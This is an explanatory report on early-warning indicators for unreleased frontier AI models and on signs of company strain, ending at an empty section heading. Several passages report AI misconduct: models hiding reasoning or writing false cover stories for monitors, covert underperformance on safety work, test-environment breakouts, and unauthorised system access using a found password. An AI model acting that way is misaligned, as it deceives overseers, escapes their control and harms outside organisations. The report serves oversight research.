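# Early warning signs in frontier AI development outside public view

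## What disappears from view when a frontier model stays inside the company

A frontier model is one of the most generally capable AI models of its time. A few companies build such models, and their staff work with each one before the public can. Some models may never be released. On 5 December 2026, two of these companies, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted officials about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

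They also wrote that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms meant to withstand attack by a future quantum computer. Outsiders cannot check either assurance, but they can weigh how the companies are treating their own systems. Both have brought forward their switch to the newer standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, which would be a costly response to a trivial finding.

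The government knew because the companies told it. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and two other federal cyber offices announced that American companies "have disclosed discoveries" affecting some cryptography now in use. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post, cites two anonymous sources who say the NSA is considering a requirement that it get a first look at any significant finding of this kind. If they are right, no such requirement existed in the autumn, and the companies probably disclosed their discoveries voluntarily.

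Everyone else got a warning with little detail. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* on 2 December that it was unclear whether the agencies meant a new discovery. The warning might have referred to research Anthropic had published days earlier on lattice cryptography, a different family of methods. The companies ruled this out three days later. Soghoian (2026) complained in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the government would not name the weak encryption while the experts who could explain the matter stayed quiet. People acted on the warning anyway. Reuters reported that the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and that Google and the software community Mozilla sped up their moves to stronger encryption.

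Anthropic had handled similar work quite differently in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. One is on HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme, and the other is on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Outsiders could start checking both attacks at once, and a day later a cryptography blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explained how. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up, and checking it takes either a machine-checkable proof or a good deal of expert attention.

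The July attacks affected no system in use. The December weaknesses do concern cryptography in use, and publishing the methods would have given them to attackers, so the secrecy is easy to defend. But it is a problem for anyone who relies on publication for warning, because the company has stronger reasons to withhold a finding the more dangerous it is.

### The signals that come with release

Internal deployment is a company's use of a model it built, including to develop further AI, whether or not the public also has access to the model. The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between a company's best internal model and its best released model on the same day. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses "internal deployment" more narrowly, for a model available only inside the company, and compares that case with release to customers.

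Releasing a model reveals information about it, whether or not the company wants that. Kwon and Casper list five sources of this information: the model's arrival on the market, users' reports, researchers' analysis, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny. Each provides less information, or none, when the model stays inside the company.

| Signal | If the company releases the model | If the model stays inside |
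|---|---|---|
| Arrival on the market | Everyone learns that the model exists, and when | Nobody outside need learn that it exists |
| Users' reports | Strangers try uses that the developer did not foresee, and complain in public | Only employees use it, and they complain to colleagues |
| Outside testing | Any researcher with an account can run tests | Only testers whom the company invites can |
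| Press | Reporters can try the model and talk to customers | Reporters depend on leaks and announcements |
| Competitors' scrutiny | Rivals compare it with their own models and dispute its maker's claims | Rivals see only the results that the company publishes |

Kwon and Casper go further and write that internal deployment generates no such signals. As of late 2026, that is a little too strong. Companies have announced results from unreleased models, employees have talked to reporters, and a model that reaches outside systems can leave traces with whoever runs them. But announcements depend on the company's choice, employee accounts depend on someone's willingness to talk, and the traces appear only once something has gone wrong. Authorities are left without a steady flow of information that they could monitor routinely.

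The loss matters more because the internal model often differs from the version the public gets a few months later. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request and which companies use for research because refusals get in the way. A company may also let an internal model read its private code, write experimental code and start training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do on the company's servers. Staff with the right permissions can rewrite the model's standing instructions, or connect it to other models so that one selects which of the others to call. A researcher who tests the released version is therefore testing a more restricted system, even when both versions come from the same underlying model.

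Internal systems also lack natural points for assessment. Customers build software on a released model and want it to stay the same for a while, so the developer ships versions. Internal users don't need fixed versions, so engineers can keep training a model on the company's own code, adding tools, and splitting off variants for different jobs. Staff may go from experimenting with the model to relying on it daily without a clear deployment date. An assessment made in January may no longer describe the system in use in March.

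Companies also use their internal models to build the next ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that Claude was "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Kwon and Casper call internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment for this reason. So decisions that no outsider can examine help determine which models the public gets later, and how soon.

When only known employees can use a model, criminals elsewhere get no help from it unless somebody steals it, so the lack of outside visibility does not make internal use worse than release on balance. But keeping the model inside the company also removes most of the evidence about its other hazards. Some industries do not accept this loss of evidence, and officials see risky activity while it is happening, well before a finished product reaches a customer. Kwon and Casper point to US nuclear plants,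 where government inspectors work on site with real-time monitoring data, and to drug companies, which must send the regulator their trial protocols and results before and during testing.

An AI regulator could in principle demand a model's code and test results, but it would need to know what to demand and from whom. The legal power to obtain this information is of little use to officials who don't know the model exists, and when a model has no outside users, only the company or someone who works there can tell them.

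### What outsiders know about unreleased models in late 2026

The fullest account is Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on the news site Axios on 24 November. It draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they have released, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. In internal tests, the sources said, the models have become difficult and perhaps impossible to contain or control. Some of the most advanced ones reportedly hide their reasoning entirely or write a false "cover story" for the people who monitor them. People inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some want the companies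 to stop training new ones, while others think the control problem is fixable.

All of that rests on anonymous sources, as does the claim that employees fear executives will put profit before safety. Two dozen sources is a large number for a story of this kind and makes outright invention unlikely, but it does not make the sample representative, because alarmed staff have more reason to call a reporter than contented staff do. Someone "familiar with" a debate may also never have used the model in question. "Far more powerful" is not quantified either, and interviews cannot establish the size of the gap between the internal and public models, which has to be measured by testing both.

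Part of the account has firmer support. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. A proof is unusually good evidence of capability because readers can check it without trusting the company or having access to the model. The cryptography statement of 5 December, which both companies made on the record, adds further support. Mills also attributes some serious security incidents to unreleased models, including the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. There is therefore little doubt that internal models can do remarkable things in mathematics and computer security, but the public must rely mostly on the anonymous accounts to judge whether developers can control them.

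Both companies replied to Axios. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. The spokesperson also said Anthropic may slow down or hold back even if that hurts the company, and that it had delayed the early training of one recent model to allow more security work. Neither spokesperson disputed that a gap exists. OpenAI's reply suggests that the gap could grow, because slower releases widen it unless work on the internal models slows too.

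The gap between a company's internal and released models is hard to interpret as a warning sign. It can widen because the internal models are improving quickly or because the company is being careful about what it releases, and an outsider who saw only the size of the gap could not tell which. A company could also close the gap immediately by releasing a model that its own staff consider unsafe.

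### What a warning has to do

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the harm it is meant to warn of. A test showing that a model can find new flaws in banking software might be a leading indicator, unlike a count of people whom a cyberattack has cut off from their bank. An indicator's usefulness depends on how often it raises false alarms and on its lead time, which is the interval between when somebody able to act sees the indicator change and when the harm would arrive.

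An authority has to trade lead time against certainty. Acting on the first faint sign gives it the most lead time, but most faint signs come to nothing, and after several false alarms companies and politicians will be slow to respond to the next warning. If it waits for certainty, it may have no time left. Lead time also shrinks while the company runs the test, someone writes up the result and sends it, and an official works out what it means. If an indicator changes three months before the harm but the report takes four, the warning comes too late.

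The cryptography case shows how little outsiders can reconstruct even afterwards. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had paused its AI cryptography research since October, and the sources said that the AI companies paused at the NSA's request. If so, the agency was worried by the end of October at the latest, and the public heard nothing until 2 December, at least a month later. It matters more how long the models had been able to find such weaknesses before anyone at the NSA knew. The companies wrote that they reported "promptly", but they are withholding the timeline, so nobody else can tell how long they took.

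If every bank and government finishes the switch in time and no attacker ever exploits the weaknesses, the warning of December 2026 may look like a false alarm in ten years, even though it was correct. When people heed a warning, they prevent the harm that would have shown it was right, so it is hard to judge any warning system by its record.

Early warning signs can point to two different problems. The first is dangerous capability, meaning that a model can now do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking widely used cryptography or escaping its operators' control. The second is company distress, meaning financial, organisational or security strain that makes a developer more likely to cut safety work or lose control of its models. Assessors find dangerous capability by testing the model, while distress shows up, if at all, in the company's accounts, staff departures and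 security failures.

A company can develop a dangerous capability without being in distress, and it can be in distress without having a dangerous capability. On the companies' own account, the cryptography findings came from deliberate testing by researchers who then told the government, so they are evidence of a dangerous capability but not of distress. The employees who told Axios that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks were describing something closer to distress, which could exist even if the models were mediocre. The worst case is a company under strain that holds a very capable model, and an authority that watches only test scores or only balance sheets would detect just one of those two conditions.

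### The laws that apply

Four laws affect what authorities can learn about internal models, and they differ in what they require companies to report. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and its duties concerning internal use apply to what it calls large frontier developers, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). It applies to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates wholly or partly in New York. The insurance publisher IRMI says the threshold is more than 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training, and Chip Dispatch reports that the law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's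 SB 315 also starts in 2027 and likewise addresses large frontier developers, according to a July 2026 note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. In the European Union, the AI Act's obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, and a Code of Practice approved that summer details them for companies that sign it. The Act refers to placing such models on the market, but Kwon and Casper think it would cover most models in operational use inside a company in the EU, because the company normally builds the model into a larger system first. When Anthropic and OpenAI published their statement on 5 December 2026, the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

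## Measurements that could show dangerous capability early

An official who could demand data about an internal model would still have to choose what to ask for. Researchers inside and outside the companies already produce several measurements that might give early warning of dangerous capability. Some come from tests of the finished model. Those from its training, the company's code records or its staff tend to change earlier but are harder for an outsider to interpret.

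### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its staff collect tasks, most of them in software, and record how long skilled people take to finish each one. They then run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

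P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half, so h is the time horizon.

In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a suite of 228 tasks. Five of the results show both the climb and the uncertainty:

| Model | Time horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval (minutes) |
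|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

The intervals are widest at the top of the range, where tasks are scarce. The suite had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. It used estimates for the rest.

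*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported METR's results on a harder suite with much longer tasks. On the new tasks that have checkable answers, public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour for the best model of March 2025. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the calculation to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. A model with an estimated horizon of 27 hours could then have a true horizon anywhere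 between 12 and 62 hours. The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Doublings of the time horizon may also represent unequal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the curve without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time, and found that thirty-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for models than two-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models had passed the easier range by early 2025, so this distorts comparisons with older models more than the recent trend.

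For a regulator, a change in the horizon's doubling time would be a better warning than a fixed number of hours. But METR can test an internal model only if the company lets it, so horizons are usually published at or after release. If a company withholds a model for 3.6 months, and its internal models follow the public trend, its best internal horizon is about twice the published one. The horizon also doesn't show which harm to expect, since a model that can work alone on software for a day could either fix a bank's database or break into it.

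### Scores on AI research tasks

A model that could do an AI researcher's job could speed up work on its own successors, so METR's suite includes tasks from that job. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. They do much worse on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a story from MIT Technology Review, describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score. The staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

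The coding results show that the test is approaching saturation, where nearly every strong model does so well that scores no longer distinguish them. METR had already written in January that its suite had relatively few tasks the newest models could not do. A saturated test can show that a model is at least as good as a skilled person but not how much better, so a company can no longer use it to argue that a model is safely below some capability level.

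Harder tests require a lot of skilled work. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would take 3,200 hours, and models may double their time horizon before the specialists finish. Scores on the judgment tasks have more room to rise, but people must grade those tasks by hand.

How much warning the coding scores give depends on what limits AI research. If the main limit is the labour of writing and debugging experiments, models that beat people at coding are already reducing it. If the main limit is choosing which experiments to run, high coding scores will overstate the danger until the judgment scores rise too. The evidence so far fits either view. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found capabilities accelerating on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have aimed their training at these fields, where a computer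 can check the answers, and Epoch AI warns that capabilities in other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

### The size of the internal-public gap

Evaluators can delay saturation by combining many tests into an index. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts 37 benchmarks on one scale. Anthropic has its own version, AECI, which probably uses a larger set of internal benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a chart of AECI scores and found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The chart includes some unreleased models, so it can be used to roughly measure the gap between internal and public models.

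A reader of the chart made that measurement. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, noticed that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and took each pair to be two versions of a single pretrained model. The unreleased versions score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. Anthropic's models were gaining about 29 points a year on the recent trend, so the gap in time is:

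1.65 points ÷ 29 points per year ≈ 0.057 years ≈ 3 weeks

The three-week figure and the employees' statement to Axios that the internal models were "far more powerful" can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The calculation compares related internal and public models, so it leaves out any next-generation model that had no public counterpart when METR drew the chart. An index also averages over many skills, so a gain of 1.6 points could include a very large jump in one of them, such as cryptography. It is safest to treat three weeks as a lower bound, based on two pairs of models at one company and one reader's guess about how the pairs are related.

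Converting points into time also depends on the slope. At half the recent pace, the same 1.6 points would equal six weeks of progress. The reason for the steeper slope is in dispute. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that the pace of OpenAI's models similarly doubled in 2024, when they began to train on long chains of reasoning, and suggests that Anthropic's models are now making the same jump later. If so, the index shows a single increase in pace and no sign yet that AI is speeding up its own development.

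### Tests for cyber and biological capability

Time horizons and indices measure general ability. Companies also test for particular skills that could do serious harm, and these tests address an authority's concerns most directly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes how biological testing works. Biologists write questions about laboratory work and compare a model's answers with those of experts. In uplift trials, testers judge how much the model helps novices plan parts of a dangerous project. Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet used both methods and also checked how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen.

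A high score on such a test comes well before any harm, because a would-be attacker still needs materials, equipment and practice. OpenAI gave such an early warning when it described pre-safeguard versions of its deep research system as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The tests can raise false alarms, since a model may know a protocol that a novice lacks the skill to carry out. They can also miss a real danger if testers use a model that refuses dangerous requests, because an insider or a thief might have the helpful-only version, which doesn't refuse them.

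Cyber tests are easier to score because an attack either works or fails, but they give much less lead time because anyone with access to the model can use a working attack the same day. Tests built on a fixed set of known flaws also can't measure whether a model can find new ones. The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 were new, so no benchmark with an answer key could have included them. An authority would therefore learn more from a record of what the company's researchers found when they let a model search freely than from a benchmark score.

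The company holds nearly all of this evidence. It picks the testers, decides how hard they should try to draw out the model's full ability, and publishes some of the results, usually when it releases the model.

### Pretraining loss

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. For a text of N tokens,

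loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower number means better prediction. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also the log-perplexity.

A company can compute this number during training, long before anyone can test the finished model. Companies had mostly kept it secret, but on 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), writing that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed the help it would give competitors. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is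 usual, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the last model.

The pretraining loss record covers 13 models, all scored on the same text from OpenAI's codebase, which OpenAI held out of training. In METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to this record, leaving out OpenAI's internal model, and found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the resources used in training, would predict a slowdown.

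The cause is less clear. In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, gw (2026) gives a mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, the steep line should flatten once OpenAI has caught up. Whether or not gw is right, the newer models predict text better, unless the break is an artefact of measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised that possibility, and OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out text to test on.

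Broader measures of capability show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis, in a note of 5 December, that models differ in how well they use many tokens of output, such as a long chain of reasoning before an answer. Loss doesn't measure this skill, so a model could predict text much better without gaining as much on tests that reward long reasoning. In the autumn of 2026, an official who saw only the loss curve would have thought that something dramatic had happened in February, even though the indices showed nothing unusual at that point.

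Loss has also stayed nearly flat while capability rose. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In those years models learned to reason at length, and nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from training after pretraining, so loss would have been close to useless as a warning.

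Pachocki nevertheless proposes using loss to set common limits, with companies agreeing not to pass a given level until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One obvious drawback is that a company could stay under the limit and put its effort into reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, which loss does not measure. Loss is also difficult to compare between companies because each splits text into tokens differently and tests on its own data.

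The larger difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which capabilities will appear at a given loss. OpenAI says to expect further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. At the rate of decline since February, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months. That gives a rough date, but no indication of whether the new capability will be in mathematics, in breaking into computers or in something else. Loss is probably best used to trigger other tests, since it changes before other measurements do and a company can report it easily.

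### Code counts and staff surveys

If AI is speeding up a company's research, the change should show in how its staff work. The simplest measure is the share of code that AI writes, but AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, and the share can't go above 100 percent. The amount of code each person produces has no such upper limit. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its average contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024.

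Eight times the code is much less than eight times the research. Suppose that research output depends equally on code and on everything else a researcher does, and that AI speeds up only the code. Economists would usually write this as

output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

and an eightfold rise in code then multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If half of the new code is padding, or serves small conveniences that no one would have bothered to write by hand, the useful increase is fourfold and output only doubles. Outsiders can't tell how much is padding without reading the code.

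Companies also ask their staff how much AI increases their productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reports that Anthropic employees say informally that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing independently, argues that this figure is less absurd than it sounds. Progress depends on computing power as well as better methods, so for overall progress to double, methods must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both experiments and labour. If the two count equally, labour must grow by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. As researchers use up the easy ideas, the labour needed to double progress rises further, to perhaps 10 times.

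The match between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cotra's range is wide and the survey answers could be badly wrong. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down by roughly as much. Unlike Anthropic's staff, those developers were new to the tools, so the size of the error may not carry over, but the trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

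Badly designed surveys add to the problem. In May 2026, METR reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, and said the report did not adequately support it (METR, 2026). METR asked for a staff survey with different framing, a bigger sample and finer answer options, and for other evidence that would show a change earlier. It did not think the model was dangerous, and its own later tests, among other evidence, indicated that the model could not do such research in key fields.

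These measures change early, because staff notice a useful model within days of getting it. An authority should ask for the survey questions and individual answers as well as the headline number, and watch for a jump between two rounds of the same survey. A steady bias would largely cancel out when the rounds are compared, though it would still distort the result of each round.

### Unsanctioned behaviour, and models that recognise tests

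The indicators so far concern what a model can do. A regulator would also want to know how often a model does things its operators have not allowed, such as accessing systems without permission or deleting data. Companies can count these acts in staged tests or in the logs of ordinary internal use.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there is no settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the model to pass them.

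A model might also pass because it can tell it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. The researchers showed each model 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about whether a record came from a test. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each company's model family, the newest model scored highest, which suggests that today's stronger models would score higher still.

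The evidence is mixed on whether models that recognise a test act on that knowledge. *EvalDetectBench* cites several studies in which researchers changed a model's safety-related behaviour by altering the parts of its internal activity linked to test awareness. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five complied with requests at noticeably different rates depending on the setting, and another in which models that remarked on being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. Most models probably behave in tests roughly as they do elsewhere, but a warning system needs to catch the ones that don't.

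Test results can be biased in either direction, because a model may behave well when it is being watched or behave badly when it treats a simulation as harmless. It may also deliberately underperform on a test of skill, which researchers call sandbagging, so that it appears to lack a dangerous capability it has. Models can underperform on real work too. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety research.

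Counts of incidents in ordinary internal use avoid the artificial setting of a test, but they include only what the company's monitors catch. They also rise when staff use the model more, so they need to be given as a rate, such as incidents per million tasks. And they can come too late to give early warning. OpenAI's report, linked in dprkay's thread, describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the company's research infrastructure. This happened on 19 July during evaluations called ExploitGym, so the act that a test might have warned of took place while the test was running.

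### How early warning thresholds work

An early warning threshold is a level of a measured capability, set in advance, at which a company says it will add safeguards or reassess risk. *Common Elements* counted 12 companies with published safety policies as of December 2025, nine of which had such thresholds. To set a threshold, a company starts with a threat model, a plausible way the AI could lead to a catastrophe, and works out what the AI would need to be able to do for that to happen. It then picks tests to show whether a model is approaching those capabilities.

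OpenAI's policy has two levels. A model is at the High level for biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help in making a known biological threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches the Critical level if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering process through connected equipment without human intervention. The difference matters for internal models because only the Critical level requires full safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. At the High level, OpenAI requires security controls during development, but full safeguards only before deployment.

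Most thresholds are described in words, so someone has to judge whether test results meet them. Microsoft argues in its policy that this flexibility is necessary while understanding of the risks is still evolving. In their policies, xAI and the smaller developer Magic give more weight to numerical benchmark scores. Outsiders could check these scores, but a benchmark becomes less informative once models score near the maximum, and developers can train models to do well on it.

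In practice the company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed it. At OpenAI an internal safety group approves the threat models. The law has changed this only a little. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, but lets them choose the levels. The EU's Code of Practice asks for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

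Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research includes a number but still leaves much to judgment. Under the company's July 2026 policy, a model meets the threshold when progress is running, or the company expects it to run, at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Applying this definition requires choosing the earlier period, measuring the pace and deciding on the cause, and the best data for all three are inside the company. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra, reading METR's assessment the same week, thought it already had.

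## Signs that a company is under financial or organisational strain

Anthropic wrote to investors in November because it was about to sell them shares, and US law required it to publish its accounts first. Such accounts may reveal that a company is in distress, because they indicate whether it still has the money to be careful.

### How strain could reach safety work

Testing, security and monitoring use money, staff time and computing power but bring in little revenue in the short run. A company that is running out of any of these resources, or has fallen behind a rival, has a reason to shorten its tests, postpone security work and let staff use a model before finishing its assessment.

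The best evidence concerns competition. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing (summarised in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, and the sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Exaggeration is unlikely to explain a drop from months to days, even though testers who feel rushed are more likely to talk to a reporter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* put OpenAI's value at $300 billion, so fear of losing a lead can apparently shorten testing even at a company with plenty of money.

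The link between cash shortages and weaker safety work is conjecture. Investors have given frontier developers so much money that there is no well-documented case of one cutting tests or security because it ran short. The incentive to cut safety work is easier to quantify when computing power is short. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, that OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing costs. If that comes on top of the work being monitored, switching the monitoring off would free a sixth of the total.

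OpenAI's behaviour that summer is a rough test of the theory, with mixed results. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on revenue, and OpenAI's losses were widening (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Yet in the same month OpenAI paused some frontier training and took on the monitoring cost, after its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic, the company in front, saw no need to pause. But within weeks OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). Public embarrassment probably made OpenAI more cautious, while competition made it less so.

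A company that falls behind may also be tempted to use new models in its own research sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over much of the work of building AI. A company that believes this has a strong motive to use new models internally early, but we can only guess whether it would do so before finishing its tests. The suggestion in SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* that shareholders will punish a company for being slower and safer than its rivals is also a guess.

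### Signs an outsider could look for

Investors in a young company usually start with its runway, the number of months before the cash runs out:

runway = cash ÷ (monthly spending − monthly income)

Runway, the time until a company's cash runs out, works as a measure for a company whose main cost is salaries, which it can cut. Frontier developers sign contracts for computing power that last for years, so a regulator should also compare the payments due in the next year with revenue. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that some of Anthropic's contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, while its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. Anthropic also warns that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others, bring debt repayments forward and endanger its access to computing power. A developer with such contracts could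 get into serious financial trouble faster than its runway suggests.

Heavy use of short-term computing contracts is a sign that a company has too little computing power. These contracts usually cost more, and the shortage may force the company to choose between serving customers, training models and testing them. But the shortage can result from strong demand for the company's products. Anthropic, for example, admits that it underestimated its computing needs.

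The share of computing power that goes to safety work is closer to what a regulator cares about. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 percent of its research and development computing between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week at one company can't show a trend, and a falling share wouldn't necessarily mean less safety work. If total research and development computing doubled while safety computing rose by half, the share would fall to 4.5 percent even though the company was doing more safety work. The company also decides what counts as safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job on their chips so that auditors can check the totals.

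Testing time, the interval between finishing a model and finishing its tests, is easier to report because it needs only two dates. For an internal model, a regulator should also ask for the day staff first used it for real work. If that day comes before the tests end, the company is relying on a model it hasn't finished checking. A short interval isn't necessarily a bad sign, since the company may have automated its tests or run them on earlier versions during training. A company that keeps retraining its internal models can also choose when to call one finished. A regulator should therefore compare testing times for successive models at the same company, alongside a list of the tests it dropped.

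Security breaches are a late and ambiguous sign of strain. Anthropic disclosed to investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case the model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Poor containment or a more capable model could explain this, and both can occur without a shortage of money. A breach is better evidence of distress when it comes with other signs, such as resignations among security or safety staff.

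### Anthropic's accounts in November 2026

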